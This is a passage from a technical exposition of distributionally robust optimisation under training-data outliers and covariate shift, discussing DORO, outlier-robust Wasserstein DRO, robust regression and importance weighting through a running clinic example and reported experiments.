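The clinic may face typing errors and a changing population at the same time. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) studies this combination for models that predict the time until an event, and warns that DRO may fail there because it is vulnerable to outliers.

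### Pessimism and optimism

Blanchet and colleagues, who assign shift to DRO and corruption to robust statistics, base this division on the order of moves. DRO has a min-max form because the adversary moves last. Under training contamination, the adversary has already moved by the time the modeller sees the data. The modeller can therefore try to undo the damage, by looking for a model and a plausible clean distribution that fit each other well:

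$$\min_{\theta} \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, z)]$$

The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains distributions that the data might have had before the corruption. If the modeller may delete one of the ten records, deleting the record of 20 gives the lowest loss, and the prediction becomes $8/9$, or about 0.89. Its average loss on the true outcomes is 2.57, almost the same as the 2.56 that ERM achieves with correct records.

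The median also has this min-min form, as Blanchet and colleagues report from work by Jiang and Xie in 2023. Let $d_i$ be the distance from $\theta$ to outcome $i$. The modeller chooses positive weights $w_i$ to minimise $\sum_i w_i d_i^2$, subject to $\sum_i 1/w_i = n^2$. The best weights are inversely proportional to the distances, so far-away points count for less. Substituting them gives

$$\min_{w} \sum_i w_i d_i^2 = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i\right)^2$$

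The best $\theta$ therefore minimises the average absolute error, which makes it the median. In the example, the median is 0 with or without the clerk's error, but it also does not reflect group B.

The optimistic approach can require a lot of computation. Unlike DRO over a reweighting ball, a min-min problem is usually not convex even when the loss is. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes estimators that choose which points to drop as a family of NP-hard problems, for which no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently.

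More fundamentally, moving last helps the modeller only if the modeller can tell what the adversary did. The 20 in the ten records could be a clerk's mistyped 0 or a patient's real outcome. If the modeller may delete three records, deleting the 20 and both 4s minimises the loss. The prediction is then 0 and the reported loss is zero, but each member of group B has a loss of 16.

Blanchet and colleagues' main result for min-min estimation excludes such cases by assumption. It applies to estimating a mean when the clean data have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains only distributions whose mean barely moves when one deletes a small fraction of the probability. Under these conditions, the min-min estimator achieves the best possible rate of error, although part of the error depends on $\varepsilon$ and remains however much data one collects. The ten true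 outcomes fit this assumption poorly if the fraction is 20 per cent, since deleting the 4s moves the mean from 0.8 to 0. The rate is also "best possible" only by a pessimistic standard, under which each estimator is judged by the contamination that harms it most.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, attribute the difference to what one assumes about the clean data. They object that min-min estimation has no justification beyond its resemblance to estimators already known to be robust. They instead propose a confidence set for the clean distribution that allows for both sampling error and corruption of a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability. They prove that any other set that varies continuously with the data and has the same coverage must contain theirs.

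Without assumptions about the clean distribution, even this smallest set is very large. For any point, it includes a distribution that places probability $\varepsilon$ there, so the worst-case risk is infinite for unbounded losses. With bounded losses, DRO over the set still emphasises high-loss points, because no assumption makes them less credible than the others.

The result changes if the clean data are known to follow, for example, a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown centre. A normal distribution rarely produces distant outliers, so the set no longer contains the distributions that caused the problem. Chan and colleagues prove that the set is then never wider than a confidence interval built on Huber's estimator, which limits the influence of any single point. But the set is hard to compute and may split into separate intervals. Their result suggests that pessimism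 is compatible with robust statistics, but that discarding a point requires some knowledge of what clean data look like.

### When a Lipschitz loss limits the damage

Wasserstein DRO need not amplify outliers as CVaR does. With squared loss and order 2, it gives the same prediction as ERM at every radius, so the misrecorded 20 moves both predictions to 2.8. With absolute loss and order 1, both methods predict the median, which stays at 0. Absolute loss is Lipschitz, so a distant outcome influences the prediction no more than a near one. ERM has the same protection because it comes from the loss.

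For linear models with Lipschitz losses and fixed labels, order-1 DRO adds a norm penalty to the average training loss. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas observe that corrupted data still distort that average, so the penalty alone does not protect against them. A Lipschitz loss works well if the errors affect only the outcomes, the inputs have a limited range and only a small fraction of the records are corrupted.

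Errors in the inputs can do much more harm. In the earlier line through two groups, group A had input 0 and outcome 0, group B had input 1 and outcome 4, and a slope of 4 fitted all ten points. Suppose the clerk records the input of one member of group A as 3. With absolute loss, the DRO objective becomes

$$0.2\,|4-\theta| + 0.3\,|\theta| + \rho\,|\theta|$$

This is lowest at a slope of 0 for every radius. The bad record outweighs both members of group B because its pull on the slope grows with its input, and the penalty also pulls the slope towards 0. At that slope the bad record has no loss and each member of group B has a loss of 4, so searching for errors among the high-loss points would lead to deleting group B.

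Statisticians call points with extreme inputs high-leverage points. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) simulated regressions that contained them. Standard Wasserstein DRO barely improved as the sample grew, because its ball of distributions stayed centred on the contaminated data. A norm penalty may help when errors make the coefficients too large, but it also shrinks coefficients that the good data support.

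### Removing high-loss cases from COMPAS

Zhai and colleagues tested whether outliers explain DRO's difficulties on real data, using COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether people will reoffend, with 5,049 training cases. They trained a small neural network with ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO, and measured its accuracy overall and on the worst of four overlapping groups: white, non-white, male and female. Both DRO methods did worse than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their losses fell steadily, so Zhai and colleagues concluded that the optimisation itself was working.

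Zhai and colleagues then trained a model by ERM, removed the 200 training cases with the highest loss and started again from scratch. Five such rounds removed 1,000 cases and left 4,049. Both DRO methods trained steadily on this reduced data set and did better than ERM (Zhai, 2025, *Contextures*). Finally, they flipped a random 20 per cent of the remaining labels. ERM's accuracy fell only slightly, while the DRO methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

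However, a high-loss case is not necessarily an error. Some people reoffend despite seeming very unlikely to, and a correct record of such a person has a high loss under any sensible model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove good cases and keep bad ones. The procedure removes a fifth of the data and keeps the cases that agree best with ERM. Most methods would probably train more steadily on those cases.

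The same effect occurs with the ten true outcomes, which contain no errors. At the ERM prediction of 0.8, the two 4s have the highest losses. After their removal, ERM and CVaR both predict 0 with zero training loss, but only because group B is no longer in the data.

Zhai answers this objection with the flipped-label experiment. If the original labels were right, nearly all the flipped ones are wrong, and they harmed DRO far more than ERM. This is good evidence that labelling errors can cause the symptoms, but not that they did so in the original data. Correct but unpredictable outcomes would also have high losses and receive extra weight. The flipped labels also probably stood out more than natural errors would, because the hardest cases had already been removed.

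Checking the 1,000 removed records against their sources could help settle whether they should be removed. Removing them is sensible if most are errors, but if most are correct, it may exclude the unusual people whom worst-case training is supposed to protect. The same question applies to DORO, the remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, because it ignores the highest-loss cases during training.

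## Methods that resist training outliers and later shift together

Zhai and colleagues propose DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), which ignores the training points with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. Other methods change the Wasserstein ball so that a few distant records cannot distort it, or estimate clean averages from the corrupted data and deal with shift separately. All these methods need some basis for distrusting a record, and a high loss is weak evidence of an error.

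### Trimming before reweighting

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data is corrupt. DORO combines the optimism of robust statistics with the pessimism of DRO:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \min_{P'} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(P')} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, z)]$$

Here $P'$ is any distribution that remains after deleting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution, and $\mathcal{U}(P')$ is a reweighting set around it, such as a chi-squared ball. For a given model, the most favourable deletion removes the points with the highest losses. The training algorithm works on one random batch at a time:

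1. Compute the model's loss on every point in the batch.
2. Drop the fraction $\varepsilon$ of points with the highest losses.
3. Find the DRO threshold $\eta$ for the points that remain.
4. Take one gradient step on the resulting DRO objective.

With a batch of 400, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and CVaR at 20 per cent, the algorithm drops two points and trains on the 80 or so with the highest loss among the other 398. It rounds the number of dropped points down, so it would drop none from a batch of fewer than 200. A dropped point can return later if the model's loss on it falls.

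The table shows the predictions for three sets of ten outcomes, using CVaR at 20 per cent.

| Recorded outcomes | CVaR alone | CVaR after trimming one record |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 0s and two 4s | 2 | 2 |
| Seven 0s, two 4s and a 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Nine 0s and one 4 | 2 | 0 |

The second row contains the clerk's error from the previous section, a 0 recorded as 20. For any prediction below 10, the 20 has the highest loss, so DORO drops it. DORO then predicts 2 from the other nine records, as CVaR does from the correct records. Trimming does no harm in the first row either, because one 4 remains and CVaR can still give it more than half the weight. Trimming two records from that row would remove group B and lower the prediction to 0.

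In the third row, trimming removes the only 4. If that 4 is a typing error, the prediction of 0 is exactly right. If it belongs to a real patient, that patient's loss is 16, compared with 4 under CVaR alone.

### A rare group or an error

Any method that uses only these ten numbers must give the same prediction whether or not the 4 is genuine. The next table gives the resulting CVaR at 20 per cent on the true outcomes.

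| Prediction | If the 4 is genuine | If the 4 is an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

The best prediction is 2 if the 4 is genuine and 0 if it is an error. Choosing the wrong one is 4 worse than the best prediction in either case. A prediction of 1 is only 1 worse in either case, and any other prediction is more than 1 worse in at least one of them.

Zhai and colleagues use the same structure to prove a limit on every possible method. Suppose there are only two models to choose from. One has a loss of $M$ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training cases and zero on the rest, like the prediction of 0. The other has the same loss $\Delta$ on every case, like the prediction of 2. If the difficult cases are genuine, the first model's CVaR at level $a$ is $M\varepsilon/a$, and if they are errors, it is zero. Setting

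$$\Delta = \frac{M\varepsilon}{2a}$$

makes the wrong choice cost $\Delta$ either way. With $M = 16$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $a = 0.2$, this gives the cost of 4 in the table. More data of the same kind would not help, because the argument applies even to someone who knows the training distribution exactly.

The clinic might be able to tell whether a suspicious record is an error by checking the patient's paper file, or by looking at whether several such records have something in common. Records that share a rare diagnosis may come from a real group of patients, although one careless clerk can also produce a cluster of similar records.

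### How much error remains

Assumptions about the clean data can limit how large $M$ may be. Zhai and colleagues assume a bound $\sigma$ on the size of the loss under the clean distribution:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell^{2k}]\big)^{1/2k} \le \sigma$$

For $k = 1$, this is a bound on the root mean square loss. A genuine group of size $\varepsilon$ can then have a loss of at most $\sigma\varepsilon^{-1/2k}$. With one case in a hundred, that is $10\sigma$ for $k = 1$ and about $3.2\sigma$ for $k = 2$. Substituting the largest allowed $M$ into the formula for $\Delta$ shows that no method can guarantee an excess CVaR on the clean data below a constant times

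$$\frac{\sigma}{a}\,\varepsilon^{1 - 1/2k}$$

The model that minimises the DORO objective achieves this rate. Deleting the actual errors would leave the clean distribution. DORO may delete other data instead, but both deletions are small, so the two remaining distributions differ in at most a fraction $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ of their probability. The bound on the loss limits how much this difference can change the CVaR.

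For the chi-squared version, the best possible rate is $\varepsilon^{1/2 - 1/2k}$, which is worse than the CVaR rate because chi-squared has no fixed cap on the weight of a rare case. With $k = 2$, cutting the contamination from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent reduces the CVaR bound by a factor of 32 but the chi-squared bound by a factor of only 3.2.

A further result concerns groups. If every group makes up at least a fraction $a$ of the clean data, then

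$$\text{worst group's loss} \;\le\; \max\left\{3 \times \text{CVaR-DORO risk}, \;\; \frac{3\sigma}{a}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is about $3.0\sigma$. This is hardly a restriction, because the average loss of a group with a tenth of the data can never exceed $\sigma/\sqrt{0.1}$, or about $3.2\sigma$, whatever the model. The bound is useful only if errors are rarer than about a ninth of the smallest group's share.

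### Tests on faces and online comments

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS and two larger data sets. One was CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task was to recognise blond hair. The other was the WILDS collection of online comments, and the task was to recognise toxic ones. Both of these larger sets had 16 overlapping groups, such as blond men or toxic comments that mention a particular religion. The accuracies below are percentages.

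| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Comments, average | Comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared DORO | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

The best result was CVaR-DORO's on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points over ERM and lost only two points of average accuracy, whereas CVaR alone lost twelve. The other gains are less certain. On the comments, the 95 per cent confidence intervals of CVaR and CVaR-DORO overlap, and on CelebA the two chi-squared methods are nearly tied on worst-group accuracy. On COMPAS, all five methods had worst-group accuracies between 67.3 and 69.2 per cent, with both DORO versions slightly ahead of ERM.

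ERM's 64.6 per cent on the comments is also far above the 2.2 per cent that Chen and colleagues found for ERM on the same collection, so comparing methods across the two experiments is unsafe.

DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs (full passes through the data) was 21.5 points for CVaR and 16.8 for CVaR-DORO. For average accuracy, it was 11.5 points for CVaR and 4.0 for CVaR-DORO. ERM was steadier than both, at 8.6 points for worst-group accuracy and 0.7 for average accuracy.

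Because accuracy varies this much, the results depend heavily on which epoch's model is kept. For the main results, Zhai and colleagues kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. They also chose the CVaR level and $\varepsilon$ by worst-group accuracy, and DORO had one more setting to tune than DRO. On CelebA they repeated the selection without group labels, keeping the model with the highest average accuracy. In this comparison, every DRO and DORO method used a level of 20 per cent.

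| Method | Worst group, selected with group labels | Worst group, selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 |
| Chi-squared DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 |

DORO's whole advantage over ERM disappears when models are selected without group labels. Selecting the model with the lowest CVaR or CVaR-DORO risk did not restore it. Hashimoto and colleagues had asked whether a method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers, and Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a positive answer. In these experiments, though, the groups were unknown only during training. Zhai and colleagues leave selection without labels as an open problem, and note that no selection rule can be provably better than average accuracy for every possible set of groups.

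Choosing $\varepsilon$ raises the identification problem again. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose as $\varepsilon$ increased to 0.005, then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5 per cent of the data is corrupt. But trimming 0.5 per cent removes about 814 photographs per epoch, and the smallest group, blond men, has only 1,387. Accuracy might peak where the harm from dropping real blond men begins to outweigh the benefit of dropping errors, and that point need not match the true error rate. The best CVaR levels were also far above blond men's 0.85 per cent share of the data, so the theoretical guarantee for groups does not cover that group.

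### Losses that depend on other patients

DORO's sorting step requires each record to have its own loss, which some models of survival times do not provide. In the Cox model, a standard tool of medical statistics, the loss compares each patient who has an event, such as a relapse, with everyone still under observation at that time. Removing one patient therefore changes the loss terms of patients whose events came earlier.

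*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* extends the idea to such losses. It gives the records two sets of weights. The outer weights may remove a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data to lower the worst-case loss, and the inner weights then concentrate on the worst fraction $a$ of the remaining data. When every record has its own loss, the method is exactly CVaR-DORO.

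For the Cox model, the algorithm alternates small updates of both sets of weights with updates of the model. Each record's outer weight caps its inner weight. To decide which outer weights to lower, the algorithm calculates how much the worst-case loss would rise if each cap were slightly looser, then moves outer weight away from the records where the rise would be greatest. Emphasising these records would increase the adversary's worst-case loss the most, so the algorithm may still remove a rare group with high losses.

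In simulations with contaminated data, the method trained steadily while ordinary f-divergence DRO fluctuated. The method also improved worst-group performance on two medical data sets, with both linear and nonlinear models. The paper mentions a nested DRO method by Huang and colleagues, also from 2026, for losses that do separate by record.

### Transport that ignores a fraction of the data

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, combine a tolerance for outliers with protection against small movements of the data. In the running example, recording a 0 as 20 puts the data at an order-1 Wasserstein distance of 2 from the true outcomes, and recording it as 2,000 would make that distance 200. An ordinary ball would need a radius this large to contain the truth. Nietert and colleagues instead measure the distance after replacing the most troublesome fraction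 $\varepsilon$ of the probability:

$$W_p^{\varepsilon}(Q, \widehat{P}_n) = \min_{\text{TV}(P', \widehat{P}_n) \le \varepsilon} W_p(Q, P')$$

Total variation (TV) is the share of probability by which two distributions differ. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the distance to the true outcomes is zero no matter what number the clerk typed.

The ambiguity set contains every $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ that also belongs to a class $\mathcal{G}$ of plausible clean distributions, usually those with limited variance. Without the restriction to $\mathcal{G}$, the adversary could place the outcomes in its free fraction $\varepsilon$ anywhere, and the worst-case risk would often be infinite.

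For computation, Nietert and colleagues first find a rough centre $z_0$ of the data by averaging each variable without its extreme values. They then limit the mean squared distance from that centre to $\sigma^2$, and allow the adversary to delete training points but not to add any. The worst-case risk becomes

$$\min_{\lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda_1 \sigma^2 + \lambda_2 \rho^p + \text{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}\Big[ \sup_z \; \ell(\theta, z) - \lambda_1 \|z - z_0\|^2 - \lambda_2 \|z - z_i\|^p \Big] \right\}$$

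As in ordinary Wasserstein DRO, $\lambda_2$ penalises moving a point. The new penalty, $\lambda_1$, applies to distance from the centre. The CVaR at level $1-\varepsilon$ leaves out the fraction $\varepsilon$ of training points with the lowest values after both penalties are subtracted. A distant outlier incurs the $\lambda_1$ penalty if it stays where it is and the $\lambda_2$ penalty if it moves back, so it tends to be among the points left out.

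One can check this with squared loss on the corrupted records, which are seven 0s, two 4s and a 20. Leaving out the lowest and highest values gives a centre of 1. The true outcomes have a mean squared distance of 2.6 from that centre, so suppose the limit is 3. At radius zero, the 20 can have at most about 0.06 per cent of the probability, and the prediction is 0.90. Its average loss on the true outcomes is 2.57, almost as low as the 2.56 that ERM achieves with correct records.

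This approach treats points as less reliable the further they are from the centre, so it can still underweight a rare group. For the nine 0s and one 4, the centre is 0. With a limit of 1, the 4 can have at most 6.25 per cent of the probability, even if it is genuine and its true share is 10 per cent.

The guarantee concerns data that someone has first moved by an average distance of at most $\rho$ and then corrupted in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of places. Suppose the clean data has a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and the best model's loss changes at a rate of at most $L$ as a data point moves. With order 1, the trained model's excess loss on the clean distribution is at most a constant times

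$$L\left(\rho + \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of variables. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in general. The guarantee also covers later shift. If the deployment distribution is within $\rho$ of the clean source, it is within the same robust distance of the contaminated training distribution. It can therefore take the place of the clean distribution in the theorem, as long as it belongs to $\mathcal{G}$.

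With 100 variables and 1 per cent contamination, $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ equals 1, which could be a large error. The corresponding term falls to about 0.1 if the data has light tails, as normally distributed data does. It also falls to 0.1 for linear regression with absolute loss, because that loss depends on the data only through the prediction error, which is a single number.

To achieve the best rate, the user must know roughly how far the data may have moved, and either the contaminated fraction or the spread of the clean data. Upper limits on all three are enough for a weaker guarantee.

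Nietert and colleagues tested the method on simulated linear regressions with up to 100 records. They added 0.1 to every outcome, then corrupted a tenth of the records by multiplying the inputs by 8 and the original outcomes by $-64$. The robust method had a low excess loss when it was set to allow for 10 or 20 per cent contamination. Standard Wasserstein DRO did much worse, but they had designed the corruption to make the excess loss of standard DRO grow without limit as the multiplier increased.

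### What happens at radius zero

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas argue that this set is better suited to outliers in deployment than in training. They reason that when the radius shrinks to zero, so that there is no shift, a method for contaminated data should reduce to ordinary robust estimation. Without the condition on $\mathcal{G}$, the set at radius zero is instead a total variation ball, whose worst-case risk combines CVaR with the highest possible loss. For the version that only allows deletion, letting $\sigma$ grow without limit leaves CVaR at level $1-\varepsilon$, which keeps the outliers. On the corrupted records, this gives a prediction of 2.67, hardly better than the 2.8 from ERM. The whole improvement to 0.90 came from the limit on spread.

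This is a fair criticism of using the method without knowing how widely the clean data spreads, but it does not refute the guarantee. Li and colleagues treat the limit on spread as an aid to computation, whereas Nietert and colleagues include the class $\mathcal{G}$ in the definition of their problem, and their bound depends on it. With a finite limit, the set does not reduce to CVaR. Li and colleagues' objection to the dependence on dimension still holds for general losses, where the lower bound shows that this dependence is unavoidable.

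They raise a similar objection to a method that Wang, Shen, Zavlanos and Johansson published in 2024. It uses unbalanced optimal transport, which allows a plan to create or destroy probability, with a penalty, instead of moving all of it. Destroying the 20 may then incur a smaller penalty than moving it to 0. The method also subtracts a term based on prior knowledge from the loss of suspicious points. According to Li and colleagues, it outperformed both standard and outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO in experiments with contaminated training data, but it has no explicit bound on the estimation error.

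Other work assumes that both kinds of damage happen before training and that deployment data is clean. At the clinic, staff might round every recovery time slightly and mistype a few completely. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Pittas and Pensia for estimating a mean under such "local and global" corruption. The error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \rho$, where $\rho$ bounds the average small change and $\sigma$ bounds the clean data's standard deviation in any direction. The result does not cover a later change in the patients.

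*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) builds the ambiguity set from the losses, limiting how much the expected loss of any available decision can differ from its value under a reference distribution estimated from the data. The framework covers outlier-corrupted, incomplete and heavy-tailed data. It gives convex problems when the loss is piecewise linear.

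### Separating contamination from shift

Li and colleagues handle outliers and shift at different points in the calculation. They assume the strong contamination model and a deployment distribution within an order-1 Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the clean source, not of the corrupted sample. For linear models with convex Lipschitz losses and fixed labels, DRO around the clean source only adds a norm penalty to the average clean loss. The penalty accounts for the shift and does not depend on the data, so the remaining task is to minimise the average clean loss using corrupted records.

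Trimming by loss would be one way to do this, but Li and colleagues show that it can miss the outliers completely. Suppose 90 per cent of the points come from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, and the other 10 per cent all lie at 10 on the first axis and 0 on the others. The task is to estimate the clean mean, which is 0, using squared distance as the loss. Nearly all the clean points are also about 10 from the centre, so distance does not distinguish the outliers. The mean of all the data is 1 on the first axis. From there the outliers have a loss of 81 and the clean points have an average loss of about 101, so trimming removes clean points. The next estimate is about 1.1, which is further from the truth. In $d$ dimensions, the error is at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. DORO's theoretical bound does not rule this out, because the bound grows with the typical size of the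 loss, which here grows with the dimension.

Robust mean estimation detects these outliers from the spread of the data. A small fraction of points can shift the mean far in some direction only if it also raises the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance is 9.9 along the first axis and 0.9 along every other axis. The algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance, reduces the weights of the points furthest out along it, and repeats.

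To use this for regression, Li and colleagues rewrite the loss so that the inputs enter as an average. For absolute loss,

$$|\theta^\top x_i - y_i| = \max_{|\alpha_i| \le 1} \; \alpha_i\,(\theta^\top x_i - y_i)$$

The best $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the prediction is too high and $-1$ if it is too low. With the $\alpha_i$ fixed, the coefficients $\theta$ are multiplied only by the average of the vectors $\alpha_i x_i$. The primal-dual algorithm repeatedly computes a robust estimate of this average, uses the estimate and the penalty to update $\theta$, and then updates each $\alpha_i$. Because the $\alpha_i$ are bounded, multiplying the clean inputs by them cannot increase the inputs' spread very much, so the robust estimate stays accurate throughout training.

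A robust average can recover the correct slope in the example of the line through two groups. When the clerk recorded the input of one member of group A as 3, DRO with absolute loss gave a slope of 0 at every radius. For slopes between 0 and 4, the ten values of $\alpha_i x_i$ are seven 0s, two values of $-1$ from group B and one 3 from the bad record. Their average is 0.1, which pushes the slope down. Discarding the 3 changes the average to $-0.22$, which pushes the slope up to the correct value of 4 as long as the radius is below 0.22. But with so few records, a robust average can also discard the two values from group B, the minority, as if they were errors. The average is then 0, and the penalty keeps the slope at 0.

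In large samples, Li and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk of the resulting model exceeds the lowest achievable by an amount of order

$$\sigma K \sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\|\theta^*\|_2$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best model, $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and $\sigma$ limits the standard deviation of the clean inputs in any direction. Doubling the contamination increases this bound by about 41 per cent. The number of variables does not appear in the bound, but it affects the sample size. Leaving constants aside, 100 variables and 1 per cent contamination take about 46,000 records. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, whereas DORO's algorithm has no proof that it comes close to the minimum of its own objective.

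The theorem covers absolute loss, Huber's loss, logistic regression and support vector machines. It does not cover squared loss, which is not Lipschitz, or neural networks, whose training problem is not convex. Because the labels are fixed, it also gives no protection against growth in group B's share. A clinic that expects more group B patients next year would still need a method that reweights its data.

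## Covariate shift and the models it can hurt

A clinic that expects more group B patients next year may not need to reweight its data if its model can use group membership as an input. Suppose the model predicts $\theta_A$ for group A and $\theta_B$ for group B. If group B makes up a share $p$ of the patients, the expected loss in the running example is

$$(1-p)\,\theta_A^2 + p\,(4-\theta_B)^2$$

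Predicting 0 for group A and 4 for group B reduces this to zero for any $p$. ERM finds these predictions from the ten records, and later changes in the mix of groups don't make them worse. A model that must predict one number for everyone does best at $4p$, so if group B's share grows from 20 to 50 per cent, the best prediction moves from 0.8 to 2.

### When the best model stays the same

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) studied this difference for maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to outcome $y$ at input $x$. A model is well specified if some setting $\theta^*$ of its parameters reproduces the true relation, and misspecified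 if none does. In large samples, unweighted training is optimal for a well-specified model even under covariate shift. A misspecified model needs more weight on the inputs that are more common in deployment than in training.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof of why the best parameters stay the same. At any single input $x$, the expected loss of $\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by

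$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)\big] = \text{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \ge 0$$

So $\theta^*$ is best at every input, and therefore on average over any distribution of inputs. When the model is misspecified, fitting some inputs better means fitting others worse, and the best trade-off depends on how common each input is.

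This argument concerns the best model, which a finite sample only approximates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that the excess loss of maximum likelihood in deployment is of order

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\text{Tr}\big(I_{\text{test}}\, I_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)$$

up to logarithms. The Fisher information matrices $I_{\text{train}}$ and $I_{\text{test}}$ measure how much a record from each distribution reveals about the parameters. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

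For a model that estimates a separate mean for each of two equally noisy groups, the trace is

$$\frac{1-p_{\text{test}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}} + \frac{p_{\text{test}}}{p_{\text{train}}}$$

where $p$ is again group B's share. Without shift it equals 2. If the share rises from 20 per cent in training to 50 per cent in deployment, it equals about 3.1. If the share was only 1 per cent in training, it equals about 50, and the clinic needs 25 times as many records as it would without shift. Reweighting the groups does not help here, because the prediction for group B is already the mean of group B's records. The clinic needs more of them.

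### Weighting by the density ratio

Real models are often misspecified. A straight line may describe recovery times well up to the age of 70 and badly after that, and the best line for a young town is then wrong for an old one. The clinic can often find out who its new patients will be long before it knows how quickly they recover. It can then weight each training record by the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{test}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

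Under covariate shift, the expected loss at a given input, $\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]$, is the same in training and deployment. The weighted training loss therefore has the right expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell] = \sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell]$$

If group B's share will rise to 50 per cent, each 4 gets a weight of 2.5 and each 0 a weight of 0.625. The model that predicts one number then predicts 2, the best it can do in deployment. Weighting held-out records the same way adapts cross-validation to the new mix.

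Large weights make the estimate depend on a few records. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. In this case, the ten weighted records are equivalent to 6.4 unweighted ones, or 2.5 if group B's share rises to 90 per cent. The effective sample size falls quickly as the number of shifted inputs grows. If ten independent, normally distributed inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, 10,000 records are equivalent to about 820, and with 40 such inputs they are equivalent to less than one.

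When the model is well specified, this extra variance brings no reduction in bias. Suppose the outcomes follow a line through the origin plus noise with constant variance, eight training inputs equal 3 and two equal 1, and the proportions are reversed in deployment. The inputs equal to 3 then get a weight of 0.25, and those equal to 1 get a weight of 4. Weighted and unweighted training both give the right slope on average, but the weighted estimate has about four times the variance.

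Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, list two main drawbacks of this method, which is usually called importance weighting: high variance and the need to estimate the density ratio, which normally takes a sample of deployment inputs. Capping the weights, or raising them to a power below 1, reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias.

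DRO can be used when no deployment inputs are available. It covers a range of possible weightings instead of estimating one. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a manufacturer that must choose a device's sensors before knowing where customers will use it. Each customer later retrains the model with the sensors provided. The method lets every training record's weight vary between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, with the total fixed, and removes only sensors that would go unused under every such weighting.

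Like the earlier reweighting sets, this one lets the relation between input and output change. The only drawback for the manufacturer is that it may keep some unnecessary sensors, but the harm can be greater for someone training a single model.

### An adversary that picks unlucky outcomes

We can add noise to the running example by making four of the eight outcomes in group A 2 and the other four $-2$, which keeps their mean at 0. Both outcomes in group B are 4, and the model again predicts one number. CVaR at 20 per cent is the average loss on the two worst records. These are the 4s for predictions below 1 and two of the $-2$s for predictions above 1, so the model that minimises CVaR predicts 1.

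When $\theta$ is above 1, the adversary uses a population in which every group A patient has an outcome of $-2$. Changing the mix of groups cannot produce this population, because half of group A always has an outcome of 2. An adversary that could change only the mix would face average losses of $\theta^2 + 4$ in group A and $(4-\theta)^2$ in group B, which are equal at $\theta = 1.5$.

| | ERM | CVaR on whole records | CVaR on inputs only |
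|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Group A loss | 4.64 | 5 | 6.25 |
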